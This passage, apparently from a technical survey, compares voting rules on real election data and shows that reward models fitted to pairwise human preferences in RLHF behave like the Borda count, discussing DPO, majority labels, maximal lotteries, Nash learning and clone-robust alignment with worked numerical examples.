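*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes, and 86% of its elections have a Condorcet winner. Only 37% of the city-ranking elections have one, but another 28% have a city that ties with at least one other and loses to none. In the remaining third or so, every city loses to at least one other.

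Political candidates have usually been selected through a party, a petition or a primary before anyone ranks them, and voters know roughly what they stand for. This may be why cycles are so rare among them. The ballots show how often a Condorcet winner exists among candidates selected this way, but not how often one would exist if anyone could add options freely.

### Recounting real ballots with the Borda count

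In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) recounted 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. The voters had ranked the candidates for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the next choice. In the 396 elections with at most ten candidates, Fox and Bruyns removed every possible set of losers to see whether the Borda winner changed.

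Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so Fox and Bruyns had to decide how to score incomplete ballots. They tried three treatments with Borda's equal steps, and two rules with larger steps near the top:

| Version of the count | Elections in which a removal changes the winner |
|---|---|
| Unranked candidates share the leftover points equally | 4.3% |
| Unranked candidates get nothing | 3.3% |
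| Unranked candidates get nothing, and a shorter ballot gives fewer points to those it ranks | 9.6% |
| Points double with each higher place | 4.8% |
| Steps grow by one point with each higher place | 5.1% |

Even the highest rate is well below the 17.8% expected for three candidates under impartial culture. Real contests are usually less close than those in the model, and some of these elections had only two candidates, so removing the loser could not change the winner. Most of the failures occurred because the Borda count did not elect the Condorcet winner. When unranked candidates share the leftover points, this happened in 3.1% of the elections with a Condorcet winner.

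One of the failures was the 2022 election for District 6 of the Alaska House of Representatives. Sarah Vance, a Republican, faced two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance had 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes, a majority, and Bryant had 351. If unranked candidates share the leftover points, Flora still wins the Borda count, by 20,871 points to 20,778.5.

The formula for the gap between two candidates explains how Bryant decided the result:

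| Source of the gap | Vance's lead over Flora |
|---|---|
| Head-to-head contest, 5,001 votes to 4,393 | +608 |
| Complete ballots with Bryant between them, 318 for Vance and 2,118 for Flora | −1,800 |
| Ballots naming only one of them, 3,907 for Vance and 1,708 for Flora | +1,099.5 |
| Total | −92.5 |

In the comparison with Bryant, a ballot that names only Vance gives Vance one point and Flora half a point, so it adds half a point to Vance's lead. If Bryant withdraws, Vance wins by 608 votes. Half of Flora's supporters ranked Bryant second, while most of Vance's supporters ranked nobody else. Bryant therefore helped Flora, just as C helps B in the five-voter election. The result also depends on how the count treats incomplete ballots, and Vance wins under three of the five versions.

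Removing a losing candidate sometimes changes the winner under instant runoff but not under the Borda count. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, instant runoff eliminated Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, and elected Mary Peltola. If Sarah Palin had not run, Begich would have won. All five versions of the Borda count elect Begich, and he still wins if either Palin or Peltola is removed.

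However, such failures of instant runoff are uncommon. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) concludes that instant runoff almost always elects the Condorcet winner and avoids spoilers. Fox and Bruyns cite a spoiler rate of 1.6% from that research, but warn that it used a different set of elections. Leaving out elections that ended in the first round, as that set did, tends to raise the rate, so a comparison on the same elections might favour instant runoff even more.

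Outside politics, the Borda count can elect the Condorcet winner less often. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, the rate is lowest for Formula 1 motor racing results, at 77%. In the other 23%, the Condorcet winner would beat the Borda winner if all the other candidates dropped out.

Removing a candidate has more chances to matter in elections for several seats, because it only has to change who takes the last seat. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2024) recounted 999 Scottish council elections, removing one loser at a time. Under the Borda count, which fills the seats with the highest scorers, a removal changes the elected group in 165 elections if every unranked candidate gets the points for the next free place on the ballot, and in 44 if unranked candidates get no points. A removal changes the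 group in 4 elections under a method based on majority comparisons, and in 49 under the single transferable vote, the system Scotland uses for these elections.

Brubach and colleagues also checked whom the spoilers helped. In the version with 165 failures, the voters who ranked the spoiler first preferred the candidate who won because the spoiler ran to the one who would otherwise have won in 94% of cases, so the spoiler usually helped a candidate its supporters liked rather than splitting their votes. When unranked candidates get no points, this was true in only 26% of cases, and most spoilers hurt the candidate their supporters preferred, as in plurality elections.

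### Candidates added to change the result

The voters and parties in these elections were responding to instant runoff or the single transferable vote. Under the Borda count, parties would have a reason to nominate extra candidates, which could raise the failure rate.

Brubach and colleagues added an artificial clone to the Scottish ballots, just below an existing candidate wherever that candidate appeared. In 770 of the 999 elections, at least one losing candidate would gain a seat this way under the Borda count that gives unranked candidates the next free place. The number fell to 223 under the Borda count that gives unranked candidates no points, and to zero under the single transferable vote.

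If half the voters rank the clone above the original instead, the numbers fall from 770 to 479 and from 223 to 4, so here too a clone helps most when voters agree that it is worse than the original. These figures assume that voters keep ranking sincerely and that the party's opponents do not respond, but opponents could nominate clones of their own, and voters could move the clones down their ballots.

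Two Pacific island countries use rules of this family. According to Fox and Bruyns, legislators in Kiribati rank four colleagues under the Borda count, and the four with the most points run in a national plurality election for president. Nauru elects its legislators from multi-seat districts and gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

In Kiribati's system, a disciplined group can use its lower rankings to keep a rival off the national ballot. Suppose a share p of the members rank the same four colleagues, varying the order so that each colleague averages 2.5 points per ballot. Everyone else ranks the rival first, for 4 points, and ranks none of the four. The rival misses the final four if 2.5p is greater than 4(1 − p), so the group needs more than 8/13 of the members, or about 62%. With Nauru's points it would need about 66%, and if each member voted for only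 one candidate, it would need 80%.

Nauru's points also limit the effect of clones in an election for one seat. Suppose again that a share p of the voters prefers A to B, and that every voter ranks B's clones directly below B. With one clone, B wins the Borda count if p is below 2/3, but wins under Nauru's points only if p is below 4/7. Under Nauru's points, unlike Borda's, A wins against any number of clones if p is at least 2/3. A's supporters give B half a point however many clones run, so each of their ballots gives A a lead of half a point over B.

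This protection comes from making first place worth much more than second, so Nauru's rule shares a weakness of plurality. In an example from Fox and Bruyns with 15 voters, 4 rank A > B > C, 3 rank A > C > B, 4 rank B > C > A and 4 rank C > B > A. A wins under Nauru's rule with 9.67 points to 9 for B and 8.83 for C, although 8 of the 15 voters rank A last. If either B or C withdraws, the other beats A by 8 votes to 7.

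## Why a reward model fitted to comparisons behaves like the Borda count

When developers train an AI system on human preferences, AI-written responses take the place of election candidates, and the developers' choices determine which responses people compare and how often. Under idealised conditions, the scores fitted to those comparisons rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. Adding a response that nobody would choose can therefore change which of two others the system learns to give.

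### From comparisons to a trained model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Further training then makes the AI model more likely to produce responses with high scores, or rewards.

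The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

probability that y beats z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

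Developers fit the rewards by minimising a logistic loss. Each comparison that y wins against z adds ln(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) to the loss. This term is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of that result. It is close to zero if y has a much higher reward than z, and large if y has a much lower one.

The further training includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the AI model could represent any set of probabilities, the best trade-off between reward and this penalty would be to multiply each response's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescale the results to add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β measures how heavily training weights reward relative to the penalty. When β is large, a small difference in reward produces a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

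### The theorem and its proof

Take a single prompt. Let D(y) be the comparison distribution, meaning the probability that a response drawn for comparison is y, and suppose that developers draw both responses in a pair independently from D. Let P(y, z) be the share of labellers who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. The Borda score becomes an average:

Borda score of y = the sum of D(z) × P(y, z) over all responses z.

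This is the probability that a random labeller prefers y to a randomly drawn response. If all responses are equally common, ranking them by this probability gives the same order as adding up each response's votes across all its two-way contests.

The theorem also needs two idealisations. There are enough comparisons to reveal every P(y, z) exactly, and the reward model can give each response any number at all. The proof, as Halpern and colleagues present it, has three steps:

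1. Raising r(y) reduces the loss on comparisons that y wins and increases it on those that y loses. The derivative of the average loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to D(y) times the sum of D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] over all z.
2. At the minimum this derivative is zero. The average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y therefore equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
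3. The predicted average is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The last step works because every response is compared with the same mix of opponents. If developers pair some responses mainly with weak opponents, f differs between responses and the theorem no longer applies.

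The loss may also have no finite minimum. If one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, widening the reward gap between the two groups always reduces the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty for large rewards. When all pairs are equally likely, as the paper assumes, the penalty adds the same increasing term to f for every response, so the order still matches the Borda scores.

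Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the comparison results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

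Siththaranjan and colleagues also explained where the disagreement comes from. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeller's identity and the instruction the labeller followed, which varies in a well-known dataset that combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness. The "voters" in the theorem can therefore be criteria as well as people, so a reward model may carry out a Borda count even when all the labellers have the same opinions.

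### The five-voter election as training data

Suppose the five voters from the first section are labellers who compare all pairs equally often. Three have the ranking A, B, C and two have B, C, A. With A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B has the highest reward, although three of the five labellers prefer A to B.

The fitted model gets every contest wrong by the same amount:

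| Contest | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | +0.18 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| C over A | 0.40 | 0.22 | +0.18 |

The fit underestimates A's win rate against B and overestimates its win rate against C by the same amount, so A's average win rate is correct. The errors for B and C cancel in the same way. Together the errors form a cycle, much like the cyclic part of the majority margins, which doesn't affect the result under Young's axioms. A's majority over B belongs to that part, so the fitted scores don't reflect it.

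If developers leave C out, only the comparisons between A and B remain. The model then fits them exactly, and A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Two papers use the same profile to criticise RLHF. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, present it as five people choosing a favourite colour. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, present it as five labellers ranking three responses. They point out that if training maximises reward without limit, the system will always give the Borda winner, even though a majority prefers another response.

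Training doesn't have to go that far to have a large effect. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 10. After training on the rewards fitted with C, the system outputs B about 95% of the time. If C is absent and the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the trained system outputs A about 98% of the time.

### How often the third response appears

Removing C altogether is an extreme step. Developers can also change how often C appears, and the definition of the Borda score shows the effect on any two responses a and b:

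Borda score of a − Borda score of b = [D(a) + D(b)] × [P(a, b) − 1/2] + the sum of D(c) × [P(a, c) − P(b, c)] over every other response c.

The direct comparison between a and b counts in proportion to how common a and b are, and comparisons with any other response count in proportion to how common that response is.

Let s be C's share of the comparison distribution in the five-voter example. 60% of labellers prefer A to B, so the direct contest contributes 0.1 × (1 − s) to A's lead over B. 60% prefer A to C, but 100% prefer B to C, so comparisons with C contribute −0.4 × s. The total is 0.1 − 0.5s, so B comes first only if C's share is more than one fifth. This threshold doesn't depend on how the remaining share is split between A and B, because the formula uses only their combined share.

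When C's share is exactly one fifth, A and B have the same reward, and C's reward is lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. Comparing all the responses equally often gives C a share of one third, well above the threshold. Deleting C reduces its share to zero, but reducing it to one sixth would already put A first.

Removing a candidate is therefore the extreme case of changing how developers sample responses. Recruiting more labellers doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the developers know every win rate exactly.

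### Luce's independence and a false assumption

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's independence, which means the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. The ratio for A and B is e^(r(A)) to e^(r(B)), and C does not appear in it. Even so, a ranking fitted with this model fails the removal test.

Luce's independence describes what happens when C is removed and the rewards stay fixed. The removal test requires refitting the reward model to the remaining comparisons, which can change the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is false for the five labellers as a group. If it were true, refitting would leave the difference between A's and B's rewards unchanged, because that difference would always equal the log odds of A beating B in a direct comparison.

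Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Among the five labellers, the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for A over C, so the odds for B over C would have to be even. But all five prefer B to C, so no set of rewards can match all three contests. How the fit spreads the errors depends on how often each pair appears in the data, so changing the mix of comparisons changes the rewards.

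The labellers need not be perfectly consistent for this to happen. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a population can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even if every individual in it does. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, turn the odds calculation into a measure of the problem by adding up the log odds around any three responses (y over z, z over w and w over y). The sum is zero if some set of rewards fits all three contests exactly, and the further it is from zero, the worse the best fit must be.

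### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI model on the comparisons without a reward model. The best model for a given reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr). Any trained model therefore implies a reward for each response, equal to (1/β) log(trained probability / starting probability) plus a constant. DPO puts these implied rewards into the same logistic loss.

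The theorem therefore applies again, as Shirali and colleagues show. With unlimited data, the higher a response's Borda score, the larger the proportional increase in its probability over the starting model after DPO training. The response with the highest score may still not become the most common if the starting model rarely produced it.

Shirali and colleagues show the dependence on sampling with two equal-sized groups of users. The three responses are X, Y and Z, and each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards below.

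| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With X and Y equally common, raising Z's share of the comparison distribution from 0.02 to 0.04 changes DPO's preference from Y to X. The Borda formula puts the threshold at about 0.037. Over the whole population, Y beats X by only 50.2% to 49.8%, while X beats Z by 57.5% to 42.5% and Y beats Z by 52% to 48%. A small share for Z is enough to reverse the preference because X and Y are almost tied. In the five-voter example, by contrast, A's majority was 60% and C needed a share of one fifth. An unintended change in sampling is therefore most likely to matter where opinion is closely divided.

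Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They treated the answers as four responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When the answers were sampled equally, the third had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's first preference. When a fifth of the sampling probability was shifted between answers, a different one ranked first. They picked this question from many and calculated the comparisons from a model of the answers, so the example shows that realistic disagreement can produce the effect, but not how often it does.

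Some other methods train the AI model to maximise its win rate against a fixed reference policy, which gives each response with a fixed probability. Shirali and colleagues note that one of them, identity preference optimization, uses the Borda score as its objective. This is because the win rate of a response y against the reference policy is the sum of P(y, z) over all z, weighted by how often the policy gives z. That sum is y's Borda score, with the reference policy as the comparison distribution.

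These methods therefore have the same problem. Against a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, B wins 63% of the time in the five-voter example and A wins 57%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. If the reference policy gives only A and B, equally often, A wins 55% and B wins 45%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training goes, but it doesn't change which response has the higher score. The result may differ if the opponent can adapt, because a Condorcet winner wins at least half the time against any opponent.

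### When sampling makes no difference

The formula for the gap between two responses also shows when the comparison distribution cannot change their order. If a beats b head to head and does at least as well as b against every other response, no term in the formula is negative, and a has the higher reward under every comparison distribution. If a beats b but does worse than b against some third response c, a large enough share of comparisons against c gives b the higher reward.

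This condition holds when the Bradley–Terry model is true of the whole population. If one response has a higher true reward than another, it then beats the other head to head and has a better win rate against any third response. Liu and colleagues prove that the response with the highest reward is then the Condorcet winner. The fit recovers the true differences in reward from any mix of comparisons that links the responses together, so removing a response does not change the differences among the rest. This is roughly the case when labellers agree about what makes a response good and differ only through random error. Halpern and colleagues say that standard methods have worked well on such tasks, but that in many other contexts people's views of correct behaviour differ with their background and culture.

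Unanimous preferences are also safe, since a dominated response always has a lower Borda score than the response that dominates it, however developers sample.

A fitted reward model can disagree with a majority even when majority preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The five-voter example has no cycle, and any rewards in the order A, B, C would agree with all three majorities. Minimizing the logistic loss gives the order B, A, C because it matches average win rates rather than majorities.

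If majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function can agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also prove that, if every labeller's ranking is random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Assuming random rankings greatly exaggerates how often political elections lack a Condorcet winner, and preferences between AI responses may also be less random.

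According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF does elect Condorcet winners if a single person labels each pair. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so when A and B both beat C, B can no longer beat it by a larger margin. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward under every comparison distribution, because no other response can do better against any opponent.

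The guarantee is limited because a single label records one person's opinion, which may not agree with the majority. Suppose a different labeller, drawn at random from the five-voter population, judges each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both of its comparisons whenever the label for A against B goes to B, which has probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. B is therefore slightly more likely than A to come first. The guarantee applies to the winner according to the recorded labels, which may not be the population's Condorcet winner.

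In a real dataset with one label per pair, the effective win rates may still fall between 0 and 1. Reward models give similar responses similar rewards, which in effect averages the labels for many similar pairs. If one kind of response wins in 60% of those pairs, they affect the fit much like a single pair with a win rate of 0.6, and the model again behaves like the Borda count.

Taking a majority vote among several labellers for each pair is more reliable. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this before fitting because they treat disagreement as noise. If all responses are equally common, the fit then ranks them by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's procedure. In the five-voter example, A wins two contests, B one and C none. A Condorcet winner comes first under any comparison distribution, by the same argument as for single labels.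 However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous preference, and when there is no Condorcet winner, the result can still depend on sampling.

### Reward models with limited flexibility

The theorem assumes that each response can have its own reward, independent of the others. A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the response, which is how it can score responses that nobody has compared. Calculating rewards this way breaks the exact match with the Borda count and can also break the guarantee about unanimous preferences.

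In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each voter also ranks the responses by a weighted sum of these features, so the reward model can represent any single voter's ranking. They prove that fitting the weights with the logistic loss, or with many similar losses, can give a response a lower reward than another even though every voter prefers it. The fit can also fail to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the construction, which uses six candidates in two groups of three.

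Four responses are enough to show the problem. Each has two features:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a′ | 2 | 1.02 | 1.816 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1.820 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four voters weight both features equally and rank the responses a′, a, b, c. A fifth gives feature 1 a weight of −2 and feature 2 a weight of 1, and ranks them c, b, a′, a. All five give feature 2 a positive weight, so all five prefer a′ to a. But when every pair is compared equally often, minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of about 1.02 for feature 1 and −0.22 for feature 2, and response a gets the highest reward.

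The weight on feature 2 determines both the order of a′ and a and where b lies between c and the pair at the top. The comparisons of b with the other three responses favour placing b closer to c than to a, which requires a negative weight. The unanimous preference for a′ over a favours a positive weight, but the two differ by only 0.02 on this feature, so the weight hardly affects the loss from that comparison. If each response could have its own reward, a′ would come first, with a Borda score of 13 to 8 for a.

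The difference in reward between a and a′ is so small that few developers would notice it. The example matters mainly because no standard voting rule would fail in this way. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to more flexible kinds of reward function. They also point out that the fixed features are a simplification, since developers often train them together with the weights.

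Limited flexibility can also prevent the Borda result. Dong and colleagues stress that a reward model can treat two responses as different candidates only if it represents them differently internally. Suppose it represents B and C identically in the five-voter example. They must then get the same reward, and since A beats each of them with 60% of the labellers, the fit puts both 0.41 below A. A therefore wins with C present, because the model cannot reflect that B beats C.

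Merging responses discards information that may be useful elsewhere. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into error from treating different responses as the same and error from preferences that no single reward can fit. More detailed representations reduce the first but can increase the second. In their experiments, which included joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

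### Candidates that a generator writes

Voting theorists usually take the list of candidates as given. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that voting and RLHF differ in ways that affect what the classical results mean, and they adapt the standard requirements on voting rules to RLHF. An election, for example, chooses among the candidates on the ballot, while a reward model must also score responses that did not exist when people made the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that the final goal is good behaviour from the trained system, and ranking the compared responses well is only a step towards it.

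These differences weaken some objections to the Borda count. It may not matter much whether a reward model picks the right winner from three particular responses if the trained system will write a fourth. A developer can also defend the Borda score as a sensible target if the comparison distribution matches what users would otherwise receive, because the score then measures how often people would prefer a response to the system's usual output. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise, though they note the criticism that such a rule favours bland responses.

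The dependence on irrelevant candidates, however, is harder to defend for a reward model than in an election, where candidates have usually passed through some selection. The responses in a comparison dataset are whatever a generator happened to produce. Language models often write the same answer many times with small changes in wording, order or length, and Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people prefer.

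Suppose A and B are two different answers to a question, and C is a wordier version of B that everyone likes slightly less. If C makes up 10% of the responses drawn for comparison, A gets a higher reward than B. If the developers switch to a generator that raises C's share to 30%, B gets the higher reward. A filter that removes near-duplicates could reverse the result again. No labeller has changed their mind about A and B, and the developers may not know that their choice of generator or filter determined which answer got the higher reward.

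Maskin's defence of the Borda count is also weaker in this setting, because it assumes that the candidates are interchangeable before the vote. A generator that tends to produce many versions of one answer breaks that assumption and predictably helps that answer, because the inferior versions raise its Borda score.

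## Aggregation rules for learned preferences that resist removal

A standard reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses because a generator produced more copies of a third. Some proposed replacements keep the single score but change the labels, the weights or the mix of comparisons behind it, and others train the AI model on pairwise preferences without any score. By Arrow's theorem, no acceptable rule that always picks one winner can keep the same winner every time another response is removed, so the proposals differ in which removals leave their results unchanged and which other properties they sacrifice.

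### Majority labels before fitting

The smallest change is to label each pair with the majority choice of several labellers and fit the reward model to those labels. When all responses are equally common, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's procedure. A then comes first in the five-voter election with or without C.

This works because majority labels discard the margins, so B can no longer make up for losing to A by beating C by a wider margin. Discarding the margins also removes the only evidence in the data about how widely people agree.

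Reliable majority labels also require many labellers when opinion is divided. Suppose developers draw three labellers at random, with replacement, from the five-voter population for each pair. A wins both of its contests only 42% of the time, B comes first 35% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 23% of the time. For A to win both contests 95% of the time, developers would need more than 90 labellers per pair.

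Majority labels don't help much when the population's majority preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three tie when they are equally common in the sample. Otherwise, the response that beats the most common one has an advantage. For example, if half the sampled responses are B and a quarter each are A and C, A comes first. If half are C and a quarter each are A and B, B comes first.

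Even a dominated response can affect the result. In the 13-voter election where ranked pairs and Kemeny's procedure failed, every voter ranks B above D. Copeland's procedure gives a tie between A, B and C when D is left out. Adding D leaves A and B tied with two wins each, while C has only one.

### Maximal lotteries

Cycles are a problem for these rules because they must choose a single response, but other rules may choose at random. Define the margin M(x, y) as the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Consider a game in which two players each pick a response. If the first picks x and the second picks y, the first receives M(x, y) from the second. Either player may pick at random, using any probabilities.

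A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that never loses this game on average:

- The sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least zero, for every response y.

Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn developed them in 1984. Von Neumann's theorem on two-player games implies that at least one maximal lottery always exists, and Halpern and colleagues note that there is only one unless the margins contain special kinds of ties.

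If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with probability 1. The Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other response, so any lottery that sometimes picks something else loses to it on average and cannot be maximal. In the five-voter election, the maximal lottery always picks A, with or without C.

The result for removals is more general. Suppose a maximal lottery p gives response c zero probability. After c is removed, p is still a valid lottery over the remaining responses. The condition for c no longer applies and the other conditions are unchanged, so p is still maximal. Removing a response that the lottery never picks therefore leaves the result unchanged, even if the other responses form a cycle.

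This covers every dominated response, because a maximal lottery never picks one. Suppose every voter prefers b to d, and some lottery p sometimes picks d. Let q be the same lottery with d's probability moved to b. Anyone who prefers d to a third response also prefers b to it, so q does at least as well as p against every response, and strictly better against d. Since p sometimes picks d, q has a positive expected margin against p, so p is not maximal. Maximal lotteries therefore pass the test for dominated candidates, which ranked pairs and Kemeny's procedure fail.

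Removing a response can change the result if the lottery sometimes picks that response. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If B is removed, C beats A, so C's probability rises to one and A's falls to zero. Any rule that follows the majority between two responses must choose C here.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. In the 13-voter election without D, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 3. A is therefore chosen with probability 5/9, B with 3/9 and C with 1/9. Adding D doesn't change these probabilities, because D is dominated.

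A candidate can gain support and become less likely to win under this lottery. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, the margins are 6 votes for A over B, 24 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so the lottery gives 60% to A, 25% to B and 15% to C. If three voters who rank B directly above A swap the two, A's margin over B rises to 12 votes, which increases C's share and lowers A's to 52%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense, citing a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt. In that theorem, whether society prefers lottery p to lottery q depends on the expected margin between them, which is calculated using only the responses that p and q can pick. This is close to Arrow's independence, and it is possible because the theorem allows collective preferences between lotteries to form cycles, which Arrow's conditions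 rule out. Removing a response can still change the winning lottery, as the three-way cycle shows.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model gives each possible response some probability, so it can carry out a lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Training then looks for a policy (a set of response probabilities) that does best against its strongest opponent:

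choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The margin is twice this probability minus one, so for a single prompt the solution is the maximal lottery.

Self-play preference optimization, one training method for Nash learning, shows how Nash learning avoids the Borda result. It draws several responses from the model being trained and rewards each one by its average win rate against the others. That average is a Borda score, but the responses being compared come from the current model, so their distribution changes during training.

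Suppose a model starts by giving A, B and C equal probability in the five-voter example. B has the highest average win rate at first, because B's rate exceeds A's whenever C's probability is above one fifth. C has the lowest rate, so training reduces C's probability. Once it falls below one fifth, A has the highest rate, and training moves the model towards A.

*Jackpot!* tests this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a prompt asking for its favourite colour. Three colours stand for A, B and C, and the data are 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from the five voters' rankings. With all three colours, a model trained by standard RLHF gives B almost every time. Without C, it gives A. The model trained by self-play gives A almost every time in both cases. When the preferences form an evenly balanced cycle, self-play produces each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settles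 on one arbitrarily.

The experiment confirms that the two training methods produce the predicted results when the policy is a real language model. It is less informative about practical use because there were only three possible answers, and the self-play algorithm looked up the exact percentages in the dataset instead of learning a preference model that might make mistakes. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

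Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, Nash learning produces a mixture of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, and that the mixture then contains at least three responses. They also prove that Condorcet winners become rare as responses are added. With three labellers and random rankings, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. A similar result holds when some responses are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity are bounded.

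Real preferences may be far less random than that, but a language model can produce so many responses that none beats all the others. *Jackpot!* therefore refers to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. For example, there might be many good summaries of the French Revolution, and a majority might prefer each of them to every poor one. A maximal lottery picks only from the Smith set, so removing a poor summary has no effect.

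### Keeping the model close to a reference policy

In practice, Nash learning also penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. Each player then maximises its win rate minus τ times its distance from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(w/τ),

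where w is the response's win rate against the solution itself. Every response that the reference policy can produce now has some probability, so the argument about removing a response with zero probability no longer applies.

The following table gives the solutions for the five-voter election, when the reference policy gives equal probability to all the available responses.

| Penalty τ | A, B and C with all three present | A and B without C |
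|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64%, 31%, 5% | 73%, 27% |
| 0.2 | 49%, 40%, 11% | 62%, 38% |
| 1 | 36%, 37%, 27% | 52%, 48% |

When the penalty is weak, removing C does not change the order of A and B. A strong penalty puts B slightly ahead of A until C is removed. The threshold is τ ≈ 0.43, where the solution gives C exactly one fifth of the probability. Above it, the penalty keeps C common enough that B's wins over C decide the order, as in a Borda count. Nash learning therefore resists removal only to the extent that training can make the irrelevant response rare.

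### Weighting responses by their uniqueness

A less radical proposal keeps the reward model and corrects for regions of the comparison data that are crowded with similar responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, start from approximate clones, which are responses that are close under some measure of similarity and that each annotator values almost equally, such as a response and a copy with one adjective replaced by a synonym.

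They call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has only these small effects:

- The new response and the existing one receive rewards within δ of each other.
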